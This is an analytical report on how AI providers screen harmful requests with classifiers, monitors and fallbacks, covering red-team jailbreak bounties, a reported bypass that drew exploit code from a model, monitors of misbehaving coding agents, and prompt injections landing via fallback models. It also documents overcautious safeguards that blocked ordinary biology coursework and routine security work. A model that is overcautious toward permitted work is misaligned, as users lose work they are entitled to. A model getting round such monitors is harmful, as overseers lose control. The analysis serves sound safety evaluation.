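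The probe has to score an exchange before it ends, but its training labels describe the whole exchange. Two exchanges can start with the same harmless paragraph even if only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful, so the probe could score the opening as harmless without a large penalty. They also averaged its output over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token wouldn't count as evidence that the whole exchange was harmful.

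On about 7,000 exchanges recorded during earlier attempts to break the safeguards, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than either alone, and better than combining two separate language models. The probe's scores also correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two language models' scores did with each other. Panels of models often fail because their members make the same mistakes, and a probe may share fewer of them because it uses different evidence. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the Haiku classifier did.

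In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and escalates those above a threshold. The Haiku classifier then reads the escalated exchange, and the system combines their raw scores (logits):

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Unlike in the earlier cascade, the second stage therefore can't simply overrule the first. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month in shadow mode, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of traffic, or roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

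### How well the system resisted attack

Cunningham and colleagues red-teamed each version by offering people up to $35,000 to find one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if an automated grader judged the answers it got to more than five of the questions to be at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

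| System | Cost (original = 100) | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

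The fall in cost is far too large to be measurement error, but the evidence of greater robustness is weaker. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the original, 198,000 queries would yield an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, and one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the tests for the two cascades, replacing four of the eight questions, giving participants sample questions with grading criteria, and altering the rewards.

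In about 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning a method that worked on all eight questions. Nobody in the reward programme found one for the earlier cascade that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The final system might also fail against more determined attackers.

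These tests measure resistance to deliberate attack on one subject. They don't show how the cascade handles ambiguous requests from ordinary scientists.

### Whether a flag rate measures false positives

The 0.05% in the live test is the share of all queries, harmful or not, that the system would have refused. This flag rate includes correct flags, so it is close to the false-positive rate only when harmful queries are much rarer than flags. Anthropic's summary calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false-positive rate. The table assumes 90% recall and 500 flags per million queries.

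| Prevalence | Correct flags | False alarms | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 9 | 491 | 0.049% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 410 | 0.041% | 18% |
| 0.05% | 450 | 50 | 0.005% | 90% |

A flag rate of 0.05% means the false-positive rate is no higher than about 0.05%, which limits how many harmless users the screen can affect. But the share of flags that are correct could still be anywhere from almost none to almost all. To measure that share, Anthropic would need people to label a sample of the flagged exchanges.

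The flag rate also doesn't measure how much harm the system misses. A classifier that stopped detecting anything would have a flag rate of zero. A falling rate could mean fewer false alarms, more misses or fewer attackers.

Anthropic compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the original classifiers and reports an 87% drop. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the original design on live traffic, it refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about 32%. Different traffic or a different threshold could account for much of the fall from 0.38%. The exchange classifier and the earlier cascade both refused less than the final system, whose main advantage over the earlier cascade was using one-eighth as much compute.

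### Screening by topic first

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the product, describes a two-stage check. A fast classifier first decides only whether content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model compares it with a list of biological threats and decides whether the user may see it. The system checks users' messages, the results of calls to outside tools, and the final answer.

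Screening by topic first helps with ambiguous requests. Experts may disagree about whether a question on viral mutations is dangerous, but they will agree that it is about biology. A first stage that screens for danger might score the question low and let it through, while one that screens for biology will escalate it. The disadvantage is that homework and other routine biology questions also go to the expensive model, so on a service for biologists this first stage would save almost no money.

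The 2025 card is unusual in giving results for each stage:

| Stage | What it detects | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous biology, on difficult examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The product of the two recalls, 80%, is not a reliable estimate of how much dangerous content the system catches, because the recalls come from different kinds of samples. The 96% is the recall for everything related to biology in a sample resembling live traffic, and dangerous requests may be easier or harder to recognise as biology than the average. The 83.8% comes from a test made up of difficult examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual-use research. The monitor would probably do better on plainly dangerous requests.

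The monitor's figures are still some of the best public evidence on borderline safety content, since biology experts labelled every example and checked their labels against one another's. On this test, the monitor missed about one dangerous example in six, and about a third of its flags were wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepted lower precision to get higher recall, that the system will sometimes block safe uses, and that experts don't fully agree on where the policy should draw the line for dual-use research.

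OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the same design applied to cybersecurity. A topic classifier runs first, followed by a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard that blocks high-risk answers. The card reports attempts to break the safeguards rather than recall for each stage. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration error prevented the institute from checking the final version. In other outside tests, the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak the testers had found.

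The GPT-5.5 card reports separate recall figures for clear and borderline cases, but for a different monitor, which looks for misbehaviour by OpenAI's own coding agents. This monitor rates the severity of each transcript from 0 to 4, and people mainly review those rated 3 or 4. It gave at least a 3 to 97.6% of the transcripts that OpenAI's staff considered clear cases of severity 3, but to only 69% of those they considered borderline. These figures closely match the accuracy of single calls on clear and ambiguous inputs in other studies, but they come from only 21 clear and 63 borderline transcripts.

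Nearly a third of the borderline transcripts would therefore not normally have reached a reviewer. Lowering the cut-off to 2 would have caught 98.2% of them. The card doesn't give the number of extra transcripts people would then have to read, so it's unclear whether the lower cut-off would be worthwhile. OpenAI says it is building further stages to pick out transcripts rated 1 or 2 that contain unusual behaviour.

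### More context for the monitors

OpenAI has since added evidence from outside the text of a single request. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that with GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced classifiers that read the model's activations, a method both companies now use. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also gave its monitors more context on users it considers high-risk, to catch misuse spread across conversations.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals a harmful intention, but the whole conversation can make it clear. OpenAI also ran these tests with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in every set. For users flagged as high-risk, the model itself also refuses a wider range of dual-use requests.

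More context can expose a harmful pattern, but it can also make a legitimate one look suspicious, such as a security researcher asking about software flaws every day. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

Some of these cases go to the user. If OpenAI's misalignment monitor suspects that Astra is doing something unauthorised, people using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be asked to review the action before the model continues. In software that calls the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops. The user is a sensible reviewer when the uncertainty is about whether they wanted the action, because only they know. Asking them wouldn't help when they are the suspected source of harm.

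### Learning when to escalate

An operator can also train a separate model to predict which labels are wrong and send those to people. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to content moderation. A language model could answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition", and stated its confidence. A simple statistical model combined the token probabilities, the stated confidence and any "inconclusive" answer to estimate the chance that the label was right. Cases where this estimate fell below a threshold went to a reviewer.

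They tested the method on 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, using nine models such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Combining the signals worked best on text. With GPT-4o mini, a correct label had a higher estimate than a wrong one 93% of the time, up from 84% with token probabilities alone. Results on video were mixed, with the same figure rising from 84% to 89% for GPT-4o mini but falling from 75% to 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Written reasoning made the models overconfident, as Chegini and colleagues also found, so the reported results don't use it.

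Bachar and colleagues also report large savings. On the text test, accepting every GPT-4o mini label would have cost $127 in errors, while their method cost $38. But their formula double-counts the benefit of catching an error. When an error goes to a reviewer, the formula leaves its cost out of the total and then subtracts that cost again.

The savings are much smaller if each caught error counts once. The published F1 scores imply that the method caught 105 of 150 errors by sending 148 cases for review. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an error, so the net saving was

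105 − 0.64 × 148 ≈ 10 errors

This is about 7% of the cost of all 150 errors, compared with the 70% that the published figures suggest. At these prices, reviews save money only if more than 64% of the reviewed labels are wrong, and here 71% were.

The method was still much better than the simplest alternative, which chose cases by the gap between the two highest token probabilities and sent 331 for review. Those reviews would have cost as much as 212 errors, but there were only 150 errors to catch. Escalation is far more valuable when errors are expensive relative to reviews. If a review cost a hundredth as much as an error, the same 148 reviews would save about 69% of the total cost. Safety screening for serious harm is closer to this situation than ordinary moderation is.

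An "inconclusive" answer can indicate where to send a case. Bachar and colleagues recommend sending cases with too little evidence to senior reviewers, and gaps in the policy to the people who can rewrite it. Leaving out these answers made predictions of errors worse, most clearly for two Gemini models. The answers therefore help predict errors, but this result doesn't show that the models identify the right reason for their uncertainty. Models also have to detect the problem first, which GPT-5 rarely did in PSEBench.

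To use the method, an operator needs cases with reference labels to train the predictor. The study also weights all errors equally, although some do far more harm than others.

### Google's review queue

Google tested a simpler division of labour in its own moderation system. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes using PaLM 2, a now-obsolete language model, to dismiss clearly harmless items from a queue of user-reported content so that human reviewers could concentrate on the rest. The queue covered more than 20 policies, and reviewers normally found that about 90% of the reports were wrong.

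The researchers put all the policies into one prompt and simplified them to favour recall. A rule against racial stereotypes, for example, might become a rule against any mention of a person's race. They then ran the model in shadow mode for 30 days on 2,700 items that people were also reviewing. At 95.1% recall, it could have decided 41.5% of the queue automatically, all of it by dismissing items as harmless.

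If exactly 10% of the 2,700 items broke a rule, the results would look like this:

| | Broke a rule | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by the model | 13 | 1,107 | 1,120 |
| Sent to reviewers | 257 | 1,323 | 1,580 |
| Total | 270 | 2,430 | 2,700 |

On these figures, the model had a false-positive rate of 54%. It would have been useless for removing content on its own, but with reviewers correcting its false alarms, it could still have cut their work by two-fifths. About 1% of the items it dismissed would have broken a rule, and no reviewer would have seen them.

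In earlier tests on a balanced sample of comments, the model could dismiss 85% to 99% of the harmless ones at about 95% recall, depending on the policy, compared with about 46% in the live queue. The model was given a cruder prompt for the live queue, which contained content that users had found objectionable enough to report, so the harmless items there were probably harder to tell from harmful ones. An operator who plans staffing from test results like these could end up with far too few reviewers.

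In a second trial, the model highlighted words that explained its verdict for people reviewing the content. The reviewers' recall rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11, with no significant change in speed. The trial compared two weeks with the highlights to the two weeks before, using reviewers who had volunteered, so changes in the content or the reviewers' experience could explain some of the improvement.

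### Which cases a reviewer can settle

Thomas and colleagues also examined what happens when a model and a person disagree. In their test on comments, this happened about 7% of the time. The researchers reviewed 400 of these disagreements, 100 for each policy:

| Policy | Too little context to decide | Model right | Original reviewer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent extremism | 16% | 34% | 50% |
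| Harassment | 10% | 43% | 47% |
| Hate speech | 8% | 49% | 43% |
| Election misinformation | 5% | 43% | 52% |

The researchers could decide about 90% of the cases, and they sided with the model almost as often as with the original reviewer. Many disagreements between a model and a person therefore come from mistakes that another look can correct. Thomas and colleagues caution that they weren't trained policy experts, so some of their decisions may have been wrong. In the other 10% of cases, another reader of the same comment would probably have been unable to decide either.

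If the text doesn't contain enough information to decide a case, a stronger model reading the same text can't decide it either, but a reviewer who can ask for more evidence may be able to. Suppose 5% of the people who ask how to get into a laptop without its password are thieves, and the reviewer asks for proof of purchase. If 90% of owners and only 10% of thieves can provide it, the chance that the person is a thief falls to 0.6% for someone who provides proof and rises to 32% for someone who doesn't. A model that could ask for proof would do as well as a person, because the benefit comes from the proof.

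OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity works on this principle. Security professionals who verify their identity can get help that the monitor blocks for other users. OpenAI's staff also review some accounts that reach a certain level of risk, and can ask the user to apply for trusted access, restrict the account or ban it. In 2025, OpenAI tested its account reviews on two days of traffic from people trying to break its biological safeguards. Every active tester reached the human review queue, and staff banned them all. However, persistent attackers are easier to detect than someone who asks one borderline question.

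Account reviews usually happen after the chatbot has answered. OpenAI considers these reviews useful because it expects someone trying to build a biological weapon to need help over weeks or months. A later review can't undo the damage if a single answer gives the person enough help.

When the policy is vague, a reviewer with authority to interpret it can settle the case. Adding the decision to the policy makes the review more useful, because otherwise the next reviewer may decide a similar case differently. When people disagree about what is harmful, a reviewer can make a decision but can't resolve the disagreement. For example, sending offensive jokes to a senior moderator will make the labels more consistent, but people who would have chosen the other label will still object.

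Some facts remain unknown even after a careful investigation, such as the purpose of the chikungunya research that Anthropic looked into. In such cases, the operator still has to allow the request, block it or have a weaker model answer it.

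## Blocking probably harmless requests on purpose

When an operator can't find out what a request is for, it may block the request even though it is probably harmless. Anthropic has done this on a large scale with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, and with later Fable models. There is now plenty of public evidence about the problems this causes users, but much less about how much harm it prevents.

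### The safety margin

A safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that a screen blocks on purpose so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Suppose a classifier's score is the probability that a request is harmful. A threshold of 0.5 would block the requests that are more likely harmful than not. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.01, the margin is the requests that score between 0.01 and 0.5. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic writes that the requests in its margin are "probably benign but have some small chance of being harmful".

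The cost rule can justify such a low threshold when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. A low threshold also makes jailbreaks harder. If a plain request for malware scores 0.90 and disguising it lowers the score to 0.20, the disguised request gets past a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.01.

An operator with a safety margin blocks the requests in it knowing that most are harmless. This differs somewhat from a classifier error, such as flagging a programming question about killing a child process. The user can't tell the difference, though, and a better classifier helps in both cases because it leaves fewer requests in doubt.

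### The launch of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations. Classifiers checked Fable's traffic for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

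Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average included users who never ask about biology. The company later acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

An independent test from June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

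| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. Fable's classifiers blocked some, including one about natural selection in giraffes. They blocked more school biology questions than virology questions, which the test's write-up emphasizes, but with 15 questions on each subject, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The test does show that the classifiers often blocked ordinary coursework. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, most of these blocks weren't errors, even though the questions were harmless.

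The result for computer security offers only limited reassurance. With 15 questions, the true rate could still be as high as 18%, and exam questions are weak evidence about requests that involve real code.

The 5% figure also understates how often fallbacks interrupt long jobs. Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, points out that the figure counts sessions, and an AI agent can make hundreds of requests in one session. Suppose a typical chat has five requests and 5% of chats trigger a fallback. If every request had the same independent chance of triggering one, that chance would be about 1%, and an agent session with 300 requests would have a 95% chance of at least one fallback. The actual chance depends on the subject. An agent working on accounting software might never trigger a fallback, while a biologist's agent in June would have triggered one almost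 immediately.

### A bypass inside the margin

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. According to Anthropic, the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

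Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find those vulnerabilities too. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On this account, the jailbreak reached only work that Anthropic blocked as a precaution, and this safety margin kept it from reaching more dangerous work.

The government nevertheless acted on the report. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable returned on 1 July after the government lifted the controls. If outsiders count it as a breach when any request in the safety margin gets through, an operator has to block these probably harmless requests as reliably as the dangerous ones, which may lead it to block even more.

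The 99% is recall on one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles others. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging but gave no figure, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

### Four categories of cyber use

After Fable's return, Anthropic published the four categories that it trains its cyber classifiers to tell apart.

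| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
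| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, incident response | Allow, with some accidental blocks |

The safety margin consists mainly of low-risk dual-use requests. Anthropic doesn't consider these very concerning, but blocks many of them so that fewer high-risk requests get through. The margin also includes some benign requests.

High-risk dual use lies outside the margin because Anthropic intends to block it. Yet penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, do this work every day. A tester with a legitimate request still loses access to Fable, but the block doesn't count as a false positive. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier isn't intended to block. Anthropic's false-positive figures therefore leave out some of the legitimate security work that the classifier blocks.

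Some boundaries depend on facts that a request doesn't contain. Finding a flaw is low-risk if other models could find it too and high-risk if they couldn't, but a user who asks Fable to check a file can't know what it will find. The classifiers also read Fable's answers, which helps, but it is hard to tell from an answer whether another model could have produced it. In September, Anthropic largely removed this boundary by letting everyone use Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities.

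### What the August revision changed

On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update that had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. The company had added detailed exemptions for harmless uses to the classifier's constitution, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable could now answer many more questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, which by then was the newer Opus 5.

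An operator can reduce fallbacks by raising its current classifier's threshold, but it will usually miss more harmful requests. If it instead improves the classifier so that harmful and harmless requests get more distinct scores, it can block fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones. The invented example below compares these two approaches for 10,000 biology requests, 100 of them harmful.

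| | Harmless blocked (of 9,900) | Harmful blocked (of 100) | All fallbacks | Change in fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 9,400 | 99 | 9,499 | |
| Same classifier, higher threshold | 1,410 | 80 | 1,490 | −84% |
| Better classifier | 1,410 | 99 | 1,509 | −84% |

Raising the threshold increases the number of missed harmful requests from 1 to 20, while improving the classifier leaves it at 1. Both changes reduce fallbacks by the same amount, to the nearest percentage point, because nearly all the fallbacks were harmless requests.

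Anthropic's diagram of the update shows the boundary moving so that the screen allows more. In the text, Anthropic attributes the change to a classifier that better separates benign from dual-use queries. Both are probably true. Retraining on more detailed rules does more than move a threshold, and the launch classifier was so crude that Anthropic could probably exempt school biology with little loss of recall.

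There is little evidence on misses. Anthropic reports checking that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no miss rate for either version. "Generally" could mean that it blocks 80 out of 100 such requests, or 99 out of 100. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the recall of both classifiers on the same set of harmful requests, including disguised ones. Anyone with access to Fable could check the other half of the claim by rerunning the 120 exam questions.

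### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

The next revision combined several changes. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than with the previous safeguards. It attributed part of the drop, without saying how much, to allowing vulnerability searches, which is a policy change rather than a classifier improvement.

According to the *System Card*, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, yet its safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. A wider margin can't reduce false positives by itself, so the classifier must have become more precise, the policy narrower, or both. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

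*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) explains that Anthropic kept strong cyber and biology safeguards in Fable 5.2. Anthropic's help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, warns users to expect high fallback rates even on routine cybersecurity tasks and advises against using any Fable model for professional biology research.

Anthropic has also extended the restrictions to a weaker line of models. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, it gave Opus 5.5 biology classifiers similar to Fable's because Opus 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5. Opus 5 now answers the requests that Opus 5.5 can't answer.

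### How bad a miss could be

The argument for a wide margin begins with the claim that one miss could be catastrophic. Anthropic judges that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. It also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. If a miss were a million times as bad as a false alarm, weighing the two harms would justify blocking a request with a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful.

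Much of the evidence for this danger comes from Anthropic's own tests. MCNAIR's review of the company's chemical and biological risk assessment for Mythos 5.1 called for new tests developed with outside parties, more tests involving people, and independent risk assessments. But doubts about the tests don't clearly favour a narrower margin, since the tests could also understate the danger. The review mainly concerns whether models can replace expert researchers, while Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons.

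The width of the margin at launch is harder to defend. Even if missing a dangerous request does vastly more harm than blocking a harmless one, that doesn't justify blocking the question about giraffes, because the answer brings nobody closer to a weapon. Anthropic replies that it didn't yet have a more precise classifier, and that waiting for one would have delayed Fable for everyone by weeks or months. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary measure, but it gets weaker the longer the measure lasts.

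In cybersecurity, the damage from a harmful request the classifier misses depends on what the attacker could do without Fable. Anthropic says Fable added nothing in the Amazon case because weaker models could do the same work. A wide margin is easier to justify for abilities that no other available model has, and becomes harder to justify as competitors' models gain them.

### How cheap a false alarm is

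A false alarm does less harm when it triggers a fallback to a weaker model instead of a refusal. If refusing a harmless user counts as a harm of 1, giving them a weaker answer as 0.1, and missing a harmful request as 99, then under the cost rule, switching from refusals to fallbacks lowers the best threshold from 1% to about 0.1%. This assumes the weaker model gives an attacker no useful help.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the practical alternative to being sent to Opus 5% of the time is being sent there 100% of the time. That is right for someone who rarely triggers a fallback. It is a good argument for releasing Fable with a wide margin rather than not releasing it, but it doesn't show that the margin had to be so wide. Mowshowitz also wants Anthropic to reduce fallbacks to 1% and then 0.1%.

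Some professionals lose most of Fable's advantage. Anthropic said in August that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Biologists can still use Opus, but they have to do without Fable, the better model, on the work where it might help most.

Security workers complained soon after the launch. Matt Suiche, a cybersecurity veteran, said in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that asking for secure code was enough to trigger a downgrade. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable's safeguards had rerouted routine incident response and basic forensic work. Anthropic classifies secure coding and incident response as benign. These complaints were first impressions, not measurements, but they are credible because Anthropic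 still warns of high fallback rates.

People outside these professions noticed too. A reporter was switched to Opus after asking how misinformation about cancer spreads online (Business Insider, *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity*, 2026). Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, says users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

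Benchmarks give a rough measure of the loss. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) compares Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. The tasks included physics simulation and formal proofs, and according to paddo none involved cybersecurity. Anthropic attributes the gap to an earlier, less precise version of its cyber safeguards, so Fable 5.1's current safeguards may lower its score less. The size of the gap is also uncertain because each score has a standard error of about two points.

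On a separate science benchmark, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Because the benchmarks differ, these figures don't prove that the safeguards have improved.

A false alarm does more harm when the fallback doesn't work smoothly. According to the help page, developers who use Claude through its API have to set up fallbacks themselves, and a blocked request stops if they haven't. Anthropic charges for biology requests that its classifiers block before any answer appears, a rule it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. The classifiers also screen files and search results, so they can block a request because of words the user never typed.

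Users also need to know that a fallback has happened. Otherwise, they may trust a worse answer and have no reason to rephrase or appeal. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash after readers of Fable 5's system card found that the model would quietly downgrade its answers about cutting-edge AI development. Anthropic now lists a narrow set of AI development tasks among its visible fallbacks.

The weaker model can also be more vulnerable to prompt injection. Paddo quotes the Fable 5.1 system card on a coding test in which the safeguards sent 64% of requests to a weaker model. All the successful attacks came through those requests, and none through the 2,826 that Fable answered itself. In a computer-use test, 21 of 29 successful attacks came through a fallback to a weaker model.

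These results don't prove that Fable would have resisted the same attacks. The classifiers probably sent the requests with the most suspicious content to the fallback models, which may therefore have faced harder tests. But a harmless user whose document contains a planted instruction could still end up with a model that is easier to hijack.

### How much more harm a wide margin catches

A wider margin catches more harmful requests only if some of the ones the classifier missed score inside it. Missed requests that score close to zero will get through almost any margin.

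Anthropic reports that an outside bug bounty on the launch safeguards found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Another partner's harmful single-turn cyber requests all failed, even with 30 public jailbreak techniques. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test. These tests measured the complete system, including Fable's own training to refuse harmful requests, at one setting, so they don't show how much protection would remain with a narrower margin.

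Attackers can also use other models. According to paddo, the testing company Trajectory Labs made 6,500 requests over 74 hours but got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It got four working exploits when it also used a second, weaker model.

The harm a wide margin prevents also has to be weighed against the harm it causes by hindering defenders. In Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*, security experts warned that the June restrictions could backfire because attackers and defenders use the same tools. Anthropic accepts a version of this argument, citing the security community's long-held view that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers.

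This argument is strongest for low-risk dual use, where Anthropic itself expects more defence than offence. Blocking these requests makes sense mainly if it also stops enough high-risk requests that look similar, and Anthropic's posts on the margin give no figure for that. Defenders gain much less from access to help with ransomware or sabotage of a power grid, and the case for blocking those requests doesn't depend on catching others that look similar.

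### Verified access

A penetration tester and a criminal hacker may type the same request. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Its verified-access programmes collect this information in advance, so the classifier doesn't have to guess it from the text. Security teams can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, and biomedical researchers to the Life Sciences Verification Program. Approved organisations can use Mythos with more permissive safeguards in their own field.

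Like the proof of purchase in the earlier laptop example, approval lowers the share of attackers among people who get it and raises the share among those who don't. Verification therefore makes it safer to help approved users but strengthens the case for blocking everyone else, including honest students and hobbyists who can't get approval.

Verified access came slowly. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, almost three months after Fable 5, it had just enrolled the first participants in the life sciences programme. The cyber programme still covered only weaker models, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. By November, both programmes offered Mythos 5.2.

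Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 cost the same per token, but access requires customers to go through vetting and, by default, let Anthropic keep their traffic for 30 days for safety monitoring. Anthropic is introducing a system that instead stores this data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure, where the customer does any human review by default.

Anthropic also offers alternatives to individual approval. Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes, runs on Mythos and was available to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers in September. It gives defenders the model's findings without open-ended access to the model. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic uses what it calls account trust signals to reduce false positives, which could help people who don't belong to an organisation that can apply for approval.

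Verifying who is asking does not show what they will do with the answer. An approved laboratory could conceal a weapons project, or one employee could misuse its account. Because the programme allows work that looks dangerous, such misuse would be harder to detect from individual requests, so the monitoring has to continue after approval.
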